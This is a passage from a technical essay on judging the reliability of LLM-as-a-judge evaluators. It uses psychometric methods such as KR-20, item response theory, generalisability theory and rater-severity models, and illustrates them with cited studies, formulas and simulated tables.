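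His recommended minimum standard, at least ten runs at temperature 0, has a related problem, because he derived the benefit of voting from runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0, most of the ten verdicts would be copies of one another, which add no information. A rerun test is worth doing at the settings the judge will use in practice, with the order of answers fixed and the counts for each item recorded. A low flip rate in such a test is necessary when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a reply reaches a user in distress, because a judge that would have decided otherwise a minute later doesn't protect that user consistently. A judge with a higher flip rate may still be adequate for measuring a rate over hundreds of responses.

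## Reliability coefficients that describe the test bank instead of the judge

Pupils remember a test they have already taken, so psychometricians estimated reliability from a single sitting by comparing parts of the exam with one another. If pupils who get one question right tend to get the others right too, the questions probably measure something in common, and the pupils should rank in much the same order on a similar exam. Psychometricians call this internal consistency. A developer can calculate it for an LLM judge from existing verdicts, without reruns or gold labels, but the result may describe the test bank instead of the judge.

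### KR-20 and Cronbach's alpha

Suppose a rubric is a checklist of K elements, and the judge decides for each response whether each element is present. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

where p_j is the share of responses that the judge credits with element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The term p_j(1 − p_j) is the variance of the verdicts on one element. If the elements are unrelated, these variances add up to the variance of the totals, and KR-20 is zero. If responses with one element tend to have the others, the totals vary more and KR-20 rises towards 1. Cronbach's alpha is the same formula with ordinary variances, so it also works for scores on a scale. When the elements have similar variances, both coefficients come to about

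K·r̄ / (1 + (K − 1)·r̄)

where r̄ is the average correlation between two elements. This is the formula for averaging reruns, with elements in place of reruns.

The formula sums over elements and takes variances over responses. It has no term for the judge, because one judge with one prompt produced every verdict. The judge's mistakes end up in the other terms. A mistake on one element of one response looks like noise and lowers the coefficient. If the judge is too generous to a response on every element, the response looks better than it is, and the coefficient can rise.

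A judge that ticks all ten elements for every long response and none for any short one has a KR-20 of exactly 1. A perfect scorer would get a KR-20 of about zero on a bank where every response had the same chance of containing a given element, independently of the other elements.

Long tests also raise the coefficient. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculated alpha for four LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, treating each query as an item. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. With 500 items, an average correlation of about 0.02 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.90. The judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the high alphas for style and correctness may come from the same general impression.

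When the columns of the data are repeated runs of the judge, alpha does describe the judge, because it measures how repeatable the average of those runs is. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.995 for an LLM judge of coordination between sellers, based on 500 rows with ten repeated judgments each. Working backwards through the averaging formula gives about 0.95 for a single run, close to the 0.948 that the paper reports for agreement between runs. The paper also infers that a well-calibrated prompt can make judging reliable without human raters, but this holds only for repeatability.

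*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* uses McDonald's omega, a relative of alpha, on repeated judgments in the same way. This method assumes that errors in different runs are independent, which is false if the judge repeats a mistake on every run.

### Range restriction

Reliability is var(T) / var(X), and var(T) depends on which responses are in the bank. Suppose a judge's error variance is 1. On a bank whose true scores have a variance of 4, its reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. Removing the best and worst responses until the true-score variance is 1 lowers reliability to 0.50, even though the judge's error variance hasn't changed. Psychometricians call this range restriction.

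If a developer tests a judge on responses from a well-behaved chatbot, almost all the responses in the bank may be harmless. The judge could then miss a required reliability of 0.70 that it would reach if the bank also contained responses from a model without safety training. A developer could raise the coefficient by adding some excellent responses and some terrible ones.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the effect in real judging data, although that study compared whole systems instead of single responses. Nine judges scored answers from dozens of systems, from 2024 models to current ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. On a set of questions chosen because systems answered them differently, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores. With the same judges and rubric but only ten current frontier models, the share fell to 1.9%. On MT-Bench, an older set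 of open-ended questions, the same restriction lowered it from 4.5% to 2.8%. Developers mostly want to compare similar models, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

### The same coefficient from a scorer that makes no errors

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) compares a judge's KR-20 with the value that a perfect scorer would get on the same bank. The bank holds 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question has a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contains a random subset of them. In place of a missing claim, the answer usually makes a different claim on the same sub-topic, so a judge cannot do well by noticing which topics come up. Zhu built each answer from a known subset of claims, so the gold labels contain no annotation errors.

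The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, at temperature 1. It returned a readable set of ten verdicts for 180 of the answers. Of those 1,800 verdicts, 85 (4.72%) were wrong. In almost all the mistakes, the judge credited an answer with a claim it didn't make. The judge did this for 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with a claim about an expansion valve, though the answer never mentions one.

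KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels. A scorer with no errors would also have fallen short of the conventional 0.70, so the low value does not show that Haiku was a poor judge. Both values are low because Zhu filled the answers at random, so an answer with one claim is only slightly more likely to have another. The average correlation between elements in the gold labels is 0.098, which gives 0.52 in the short formula above.

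The two KR-20 values are close partly by luck. The 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.073 to +0.074. When Zhu added random errors to the gold labels at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. But 46 of the judge's 85 actual errors were in three questions, and this clustering raised KR-20 by about as much as random errors would have lowered it.

A simulation shows how much the bank alone can change the coefficient. Each simulated response gets its own probability of containing an element. These probabilities are all 0.5 at a spread of 0 and range from 0.1 to 0.9 at a spread of 0.8. The judge then flips each verdict at a fixed error rate.

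| Spread of the bank | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the test bank. On the widest bank, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowers KR-20 by only 0.04.

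The pattern follows from a short calculation. Let s be the spread and e the error rate. The responses' probabilities have a variance of s²/12, and the judge's random flips shrink it by a factor of (1 − 2e)². Each verdict has a variance of 1/4, so the average correlation between elements is

r̄ = (1 − 2e)² × s² / 3

Putting this into the short formula closely reproduces the table. The error rate and the spread appear in the formula only as a product, so the coefficient alone does not determine either one. A bank with a spread of 0.6 and a judge that errs 10% of the time should have exactly the same KR-20 as a bank with a spread of 0.8 and a judge that errs 20% of the time. Zhu's simulated values for these two cases are 0.451 and 0.457.

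### Two indices that look like accuracy at a pass mark

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a response passes, so they need to know how often the judge is right. Two psychometric statistics, each between 0 and 1, seem to measure this without gold labels. Zhu calculated both and compared them with the judge's actual accuracy.

The dependability index comes from generalisability theory, an extension of classical test theory that splits error by its sources. For a pass mark λ, it is

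Φ(λ) = (mean squared distance of true scores from λ) / (mean squared distance of observed scores from λ)

The Livingston–Lewis estimate, by contrast, is a probability. It treats the ten elements as a random sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a response's pass-or-fail result on the sample would match its result on the whole pool.

| Pass mark (elements of 10) | Judge's accuracy against gold | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), gold labels | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, gold labels |
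|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

The gold labels are 100% accurate by definition, yet their Φ(λ) is between 0.54 and 0.68, and their Livingston–Lewis value is between 0.75 and 0.85. At the pass mark of five, the judge scores higher than the gold labels on both statistics.

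Φ(λ) fails to track accuracy because it uses squared distances from the pass mark. A response five elements above the pass mark counts 25 times as much as a response one element above, whereas accuracy counts each decision once. The index is also lowest when the pass mark is close to the average score, because few responses are then far from it. The judge's average total is about 6.0 and the gold average is 5.5, and the two columns reach their lowest values near those pass marks.

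Livingston–Lewis can underestimate how accurately a judge applies a fixed checklist, because it counts the choice of elements as a source of error. This makes sense for an exam board that draws its questions from a large pool, since a pupil who passes today might fail on another draw. It can also help someone writing a rubric who wonders whether ten other elements would have passed the same responses. But when a developer asks whether the judge applied this checklist correctly, the elements don't vary. If the judge has a steady bias, the estimate can instead be too high. In a simulation with a fixed checklist and a biased judge, Zhu found that accuracy measured against the judge's own true scores was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than accuracy against gold.

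The study tested one judge, which scored each answer once, and the 180 answers come from only 13 questions, so the intervals are wide. The claims appear word for word in the answers, which makes the task closer to spotting sentences than to assessing content, and real rubrics would probably produce more errors. The 30 unreadable outputs include all 14 answers to each of two questions, and Zhu could not determine the cause. If every unreadable output counts as a wrong decision, accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 0.928 to 0.795. These limits affect the estimate of how good Haiku is at this task but hardly affect the argument about KR-20, which rests on the formula rather than on the judge's results.

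### Item response theory and the 0.7 threshold

Item response theory is the newer branch of psychometrics, and testing agencies use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each pupil an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A pupil whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), this approach is attractive for LLM judging because its estimates do not depend on the particular items or judges in the sample. If reliability did not depend on them either, the approach would solve the problem with KR-20.

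The most developed attempt is *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi, Park and colleagues. In their setup, the response takes the pupil's place and the wording of the prompt takes the question's. Each judge scores every response under four wordings: the original, one with typing errors in five words, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. The graded response model then extends the Rasch idea to scores on a scale:

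P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, which is the same for all four wordings. Each wording has its own α, which describes how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, and its own thresholds β_k. A response whose quality equals β_k has an even chance of scoring k or more.

Choi and colleagues take two figures from the fitted model. For prompt consistency, they group the responses by score and measure how much θ varies within the groups, separately for each wording. The standard deviation of that figure across the four wordings, divided by its mean, should be below 0.10. The other figure is marginal reliability:

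ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean σ²)

where θ̂ is the estimated quality of a response and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. They require the conventional 0.7, and interpret a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects that this ratio has the variance of quality across the responses in its numerator, so it suffers from range restriction just as KR-20 does. The objection holds even though the model fixes the scale of θ in advance, because the model does this by assuming that quality has a standard deviation of about 1 in whatever bank is used. On a bank of similar responses, one unit of θ covers a smaller real difference in quality, so the judge's unchanged noise is larger in those units and ρ falls. Item response theory can put different banks on a common scale if they share some items, but a reliability coefficient still describes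 one set of responses.

The rating scale also matters. By a rough calculation, even a judge that gives perfectly consistent yes/no verdicts would miss the 0.7 threshold. If quality follows a normal curve, the verdict accounts for about 64% of the variance in quality when half the responses get "yes", and 34% when nine in ten do.

The published results fit this. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, a yes/no criterion. This is probably because nearly all the replies were understandable, since it is hard to believe that GPT-4o cannot recognise an understandable sentence. All seven scored almost the same, between 0.70 and 0.73, on another yes/no criterion, whether the reply used a given fact. On naturalness, one judge rose from 0.57 to above 0.9 when the scale went from three points to five. (That judge is identified as GPT-4o in the main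 results but as GPT-4o-mini in an appendix, though both ended above 0.9.) The change of scale can hardly have given the judge a fundamental capability it lacked.

The threshold can even reject the better judges. Choi and colleagues had the models rate whether summaries were factually consistent with the source article, and they also report how well each model's ratings correlated with human ones:

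| Judge | Marginal reliability | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.75 |

On the summary task, the three judges that agreed best with people all fail the reliability check, while the two that agreed worst have the highest reliability. One possible reason is that most of the summaries were accurate, so a judge that correctly gave most of them the top mark left the statistical model little variation to tell them apart. Since only judges that pass are compared with humans, Gemini 2.5 Flash would be excluded from this task before anyone saw how well it agreed with people. The image tasks show the opposite error, with reliability between 0.80 and 0.96 but correlations with human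 ratings close to zero.

Prompt consistency is a better measure of the judge, because it is calculated by varying the judge's prompt while the responses stay the same. On the summary task, the figure was 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini, where a higher figure means less consistency, so trivial edits to the prompt changed what the smaller model's scores meant. Longer definitions of the criteria improved every judge's average figure on the chatbot replies, according to the paper's conference slides, but barely changed marginal reliability. These results are useful to a developer because they identify a fault, sensitivity to prompt wording, and suggest longer definitions as a remedy.

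The measure does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a synonym made the judge take one point off every response, the groups would stay the same and the measure would be zero, its best value, even though many responses might now fail. Each wording has its own thresholds β_k, which would reveal the shift, so a report on a judge should include them. The edits are also very small. Choi and colleagues treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument, whereas Zhu proposes to paraphrase the whole scoring instruction and measure how much the scores change.

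Other researchers model the judges themselves. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for each rater's severity, so that a response is not penalized for getting a strict rater. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted it separately to 17 small open-weight judges and eight human raters, all scoring the same 1,600 news summaries. Reliability was 0.948 for the LLM panel and 0.859 for the humans. Most of that difference probably comes from panel size, since by the averaging formula 17 such humans would reach about 0.93. The two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.372, although reliabilities that high would allow about 0.90. Five of the human raters were crowd workers, and when Cong and colleagues compared the three experts with the seven largest judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.688. Neither panel's reliability indicated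 which comparison would show closer agreement.

### Calculating the coefficient on the gold labels

A team with gold labels for its test bank can find out how much of a coefficient comes from the bank by running the same code on the judge's verdicts and on the gold labels for the same responses. Zhu calls the result from the gold labels the gold-computed null. In Zhu's study, this check would have kept anyone from attributing the low KR-20 of 0.52 to Haiku. The check also works for marginal reliability. The team can enter the gold scores as if all four wordings had produced them and see what a perfectly consistent scorer would get on that bank and scale.

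If the two values are close, the coefficient is not evidence for or against the judge, since Haiku's coefficient matched even though Haiku credited a tenth of the missing claims. If the judge's value is much lower, its errors are probably scattered. If it is much higher, the judge may be marking whole responses on a general impression, a problem the high coefficient would hide without this comparison. A developer can also use the same labels to measure the judge's error rates directly and to see which checklist lines to rewrite. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 lines account for 25 of the 85 errors.

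## Separating variation from wording, reruns and the graded model

When a developer reruns a judge, the judge's instruction and the graded model's answers stay the same. Another competent writer would have worded the instruction differently, and the graded model might have answered the same request differently a minute later. Either difference can change the figure in a safety report, and rerunning the judge can't show by how much, however many times it is done.

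A developer can measure such effects with generalisability theory, which the dependability index comes from. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a standard account of it in 1972. An exam board can use the theory to decide whether an essay exam needs more questions or more markers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to language models that mark essays, with students, tasks and raters as the sources of variation. For an LLM judge, the natural sources are transcripts, wordings and reruns.

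### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose a developer has 200 transcripts and a judge that scores them for harmfulness from 1 to 10. The developer words the instruction in four ways without touching the rubric, and runs the judge three times on every transcript with every wording, which takes 2,400 calls. The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + transcript effect + wording effect + transcript-by-wording effect + rerun error

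The wording effect is a shift in the scores of all transcripts, as when "flag any harmful content" produces higher scores than "decide whether the content is harmful". The transcript-by-wording effect is any further change that a wording makes to one transcript's score. If the effects are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of the effects' variances, which are called components. Suppose the components are 4.0 for transcripts, 0.4 for wording, 0.3 for transcript-by-wording and 0.5 for reruns.

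The developer can recover the components by subtraction. The spread among three identical requests gives the rerun component, 0.5. The developer then averages each set of three runs and subtracts the effects of transcript and wording, estimated from their own averages. The remaining variance is 0.47. This includes a third of the rerun variance (0.5/3, or 0.17), because each average covers three runs, and subtracting it leaves 0.3 for the interaction between transcript and wording. The transcript and wording components come from the spread of their averages in the same way. With only one run per combination, the developer would get a single figure of 0.8 for the interaction and rerun error together, which is why the Stanford AIMS Lab asks for repeated trials.

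The components then predict the reliability of designs that the developer hasn't tried. For an average over n_w wordings with n_r runs each, the coefficient for absolute decisions is

Φ = σ²_t / (σ²_t + σ²_w/n_w + σ²_tw/n_w + σ²_r/(n_w × n_r))

where t stands for transcripts, w for wording, tw for their interaction and r for reruns. An absolute decision compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. If the developer only wants to rank transcripts that all had the same wordings, the shift cancels and the σ²_w term drops out.

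| Design | Calls per transcript | Error variance | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 1 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| One wording, twelve runs | 12 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Four wordings, three runs each | 12 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Twelve wordings, one run each | 12 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Reruns reduce only the last term, so unlimited reruns of one wording could not raise Φ above 4.0/4.7, or 0.85. Twelve wordings give a higher Φ than four because each new wording also adds a run. A developer may still prefer four, since someone has to write each wording and check that it means the same as the others.

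A rerun test that used only one wording would miss both wording effects. Every score would contain the same wording shift, so the shift would add nothing to the variance, and the test would count the transcript-by-wording effect as a real difference between transcripts. The developer would calculate a reliability of 4.3/4.8, or 0.90, for a single run and 0.99 for the average of twelve runs. A certificate could then list 0.99 for a design whose Φ is 0.84.

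Wording matters even more for an average over many transcripts. If the developer scores 500 transcripts once each with one wording, the usual formula divides the variance by 500 and gives a standard error of 0.10 points. But the wording shifts all 500 scores by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce the shift, and including it raises the standard error to 0.64. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with 4,676 chatbot comparisons, which three judges scored with five wordings each. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage of the average over all fifteen combinations. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the interval around the result for one combination.

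### How many wordings a study needs

In an early pilot by Zhu, a judge gave 20 responses exactly the same scores in two runs. More reruns would reveal little about such a judge, but Zhu then showed by simulation that varying the wording can reveal more. Zhu simulated 200 studies, each crossing 210 responses with three paraphrases of the scoring instruction. The rerun error was zero, but the wording component averaged 0.177, against 0.996 for responses, and Φ for a single wording averaged 0.865. Each simulated wording shifts the scores of all responses equally, so a real judge whose wording effects also varied by response would have a lower Φ.

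Φ varied widely around its average, from 0.667 at the 5th percentile of the simulated studies to 0.988 at the 95th. A developer who ran one such study could conclude that wording hardly matters, or that it causes a third of the variance. Scoring more responses would barely help, because three wordings supply only three values of the shift.

If the shifts are normally distributed, a study with k wordings estimates the wording component with a standard error of about √(2/(k − 1)) times the component. With three wordings, the standard error is 100% of the component, which matches Zhu's simulation (a standard error of 0.183 for a component of 0.177). It falls to 47% with ten wordings and 32% with twenty. A certificate that reports a wording component should therefore probably use at least ten wordings, which is more than most published studies of judges have used.

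### Wording and order effects in real judges

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels. They gave each judge every item with two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and sent each version twice. Their measure is the agreement between a judge's answers to the two wordings minus the agreement between its answers to identical requests, so it does not count rerun noise as a wording effect.

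| Task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Coherence loses the most, largely because its scale has more steps. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points, and most changes on the full scale were of a single point. The loss from rewording also differed greatly between judges. On coherence, it was 6 points for one of Google's recent Gemini models and 33 for an old 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

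A small loss from rewording can also come from a noisy judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The loss from rewording, which is the difference between these two figures, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though the judge had become less consistent.

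Temperature has a similar effect. Suppose that at temperature 1, a judge that writes its label first returns "violation" with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Two runs agree 50.5% of the time with the same wording and 49.5% with different wordings, so rewording lowers agreement by one percentage point. At temperature 0, the judge always returns "violation" under the first wording and never under the second, so reruns with the same wording always agree and runs with different wordings never do.

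Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found the same pattern in real judges. In their main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B compared two answers on each of 40 items, with 48 wordings, both orders of the answers and four runs of each combination. The study divides the chance that two verdicts on an item disagree into parts. These are three of Qwen's:

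| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

Lowering the temperature made single verdicts more consistent, raising agreement between wordings from 57% to 71%. But the remaining disagreement came from wording and order, which reruns at fixed settings cannot average out. The wording component also rose in both judges on 320 new items and 24 new wordings, though by much less in Gemma than in Qwen.

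Order mattered more than wording for Qwen. Feng and colleagues also collected sets of four votes, using two wordings, each with the answers in both orders. Qwen's votes split two against two in 19% of sets at temperature 1 and in 39% at temperature 0. Five such collections at temperature 0 produced 929 even splits, and in 905 of them Qwen picked whichever answer came first all four times. The same position bias may explain Yagubyan's even split at temperature 0.

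Wording studies with few runs have the opposite problem, because the results for two wordings with identical effects will still differ by chance. To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues sent Qwen the same prompt under several labels, as if the copies were different wordings. With two runs per label, the uncorrected wording component was 0.041, though the true value was zero. Subtracting the expected rerun noise brought it to −0.005. On another set of items, Qwen looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 until the same correction put Qwen's component at 0.005 and Gemma's at 0.018.

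Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, is compatible with these findings, even though wording by itself caused less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the overall safety score. The combination of wording and judge caused 12.4%, which means that a wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. Anyone certifying a single judge needs to count both parts. The choice of judge model caused far more of the uncertainty. Reruns were poor value on this benchmark. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while using five wordings and eight reruns with the same three judges cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

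### The graded model's own randomness

All of these designs start from finished transcripts, but a chatbot may answer the same request safely one time and harmfully another. Suppose it answers a request harmfully 30% of the time, and the developer collects one response, which happens to be harmless. A good judge will label that response harmless in all fifty reruns. The judge's repeatability is perfect, but the developer will report that the chatbot handles the request safely.

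In the worked example, the transcript component of 4.0 therefore has two parts. Say that 3.0 comes from differences between requests and 1.0 from differences between responses to the same request. Leaving wording aside, n requests with m responses each and r verdicts on each response give an average score with variance

3.0/n + 1.0/(n × m) + 0.5/(n × m × r)

A developer who can afford 1,000 judge calls could divide them in these ways:

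| Requests | Responses to each | Verdicts on each response | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.201 |

New requests help most because each one also brings a new response and a new verdict. If the developer has run out of good requests, the next best option is to collect new responses to the existing ones. Repeating verdicts on the same transcript is worthwhile only when transcripts are expensive. With these components, two verdicts per transcript are better than one if producing a transcript costs more than 16 judge calls, which is plausible when the graded model is an agent that works for hours.

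The advice changes when the developer must decide about particular responses, because new transcripts give no information about those responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes using each further call on the response with the highest score variance divided by number of verdicts so far, so responses that always get the same score receive few calls.

Estimates of the graded model's share of the variation differ. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered each of the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and five judges scored every answer from 1 to 10. The component of variation from new answers was 0.27 for a small Qwen model, 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking the stronger models again therefore helped little. On MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions, the component from new sessions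 was larger than the one from new patient profiles in four of the five models.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks, including mathematics and programming tests that mark answers right or wrong. Generating new answers to the same questions usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. This differs from the MT-Bench result partly because Wang compared two models on the same questions, which cancelled out much of the variation in difficulty. A harmful-response rate also depends on yes-or-no outcomes, and a failure that occurs once in fifty answers will rarely appear in a single one. A developer would do well to collect several responses to some of the requests in a pilot to check whether one per request is enough.

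Rerunning the whole evaluation, with new answers and new verdicts, still does not measure the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. A rerun would reproduce the gap exactly, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, since each count has a standard deviation of 5 across such sets.

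### Where the assumptions strain

Generalisability theory treats the wordings in a study as a random sample from a population, but nobody has a list of all acceptable wordings. Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, shows how much the estimated effect of wording depends on which wordings are counted as acceptable. Accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3% under four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded it because the wordings had to share an answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

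Researchers draw this boundary in different places. Messing would treat a change from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead counts a basic prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from one universe of common strategies. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their templates as "a fixed set, not a sample", so their results apply only to those rewordings. They acknowledge that no independent person or model checked whether their paired instructions call for the same judgment.

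The theory also assumes that errors are independent, but a judge may misread a certain kind of response under every wording. As with KR-20, such repeated mistakes can even raise the coefficient. Paraphrases can also be too similar. Twelve versions from one language model may share the phrase that causes the errors, in which case they provide less information than the formula assumes.

Finally, a single set of components describes every transcript, although rerun noise tends to concentrate on a minority of items. A rerun component of 0.5 could be an average over many transcripts with no rerun variation and a few with a lot, in which case Φ would overstate dependability for those few. The components also change with the configuration. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, letting Gemma 4 reason before its verdict raised the rerun component from 0.013 to 0.093, even though its verdicts seemed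 to move closer to the correct answers. The developer needs a new study after a change of this kind.

### One wording or a family of wordings

A judge in regular use normally has one wording, and a certificate could cover that wording alone. Any shift the wording causes in the scores is then a fixed bias, which the developer can measure with gold labels and correct. This helps if someone has worked hard on the wording, because averaging its scores with those from eleven hasty paraphrases could make the judge worse. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* similarly requires a fully rewritten prompt to pass its tests again.

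But people who read a safety report want to know how harmful the chatbot is, not how it scores under one particular prompt. Certifying single wordings also lets a developer try ten wordings and keep the one with the lowest harmfulness scores, which lowers the expected score by about 1.54 standard deviations of the wording effect. With a wording component of 0.4, that is nearly a point on the ten-point scale, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Messing uses the same calculation for developers who enter many variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best result.

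A sensible compromise is to certify one exact wording, which the developer must fix before seeing any results, and to require a wording study alongside it. The certificate would define the family of wordings studied, for instance paraphrases that keep the rubric, answer format and reasoning setting, and would report the wording component with its margin of error. If the component is small, one wording is enough for routine use. If it is large, the developer can average over several wordings, or try to find and rewrite the ambiguous phrase that causes the differences. A judge that compares two answers should be run with both orders, whatever the size of the wording component. Where different wordings lead to different verdicts on a transcript, only a gold label can show which verdict is right, so those transcripts are good ones for experts to label.

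## Replacing or updating the judge model

A wording study keeps the judge model fixed, but the developer will eventually have to replace that model. Suppose its provider releases a new version. With the same prompt, rubric and 500 responses, the new version labels 14 responses harmful, where the old one labelled 23. The harmful-response rate drops from 4.6% to 2.8%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

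Exam boards have the same problem when one examiner replaces another. They describe it as a difference in severity, which is a rater's systematic tendency to score lower or higher than a reference.

### Severity and the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model has separate terms for the quality of an essay and the severity of its examiner:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a score of k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the examiner's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ_k is the difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k. Suppose one examiner is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. A second examiner who is one unit more severe, and is also choosing between a 3 and a 4, would give it the 4 only 27% of the time.

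Correlation with human scores cannot detect how severe a judge is, because the calculation subtracts each rater's average score. The Rasch model can measure severity, but only relative to a reference point. In their study of news summaries, Cong and colleagues set the average severity to zero separately for the 17 LLM judges and for the human raters. Their main results can therefore rank the judges by severity, but cannot show whether the judges as a group were more severe than the human raters.

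The study focused more on the variation left after the psychometric model had accounted for quality, severity and the other terms. For each summary and criterion, it measured how far the actual ratings fell from the model's predictions. Summaries with large gaps counted as hard to rate, and these were mostly different for people and LLM judges, with a correlation of only 0.145. LLM judges had particular trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of their cases counted as hard, compared with 51% for people. Human raters had more trouble with coherence. Correcting a judge's severity would not remove these disagreements.

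The word "severe" can also mislead when researchers move from rating essays to rating harmful behaviour. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, higher scores mean more hateful comments, so a rater with high severity flags fewer comments. A certificate for a harmfulness judge would be clearer if it stated whether the judge flags more or fewer responses than experts do.

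### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most thorough study of severity in LLM judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). In it, 12 models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

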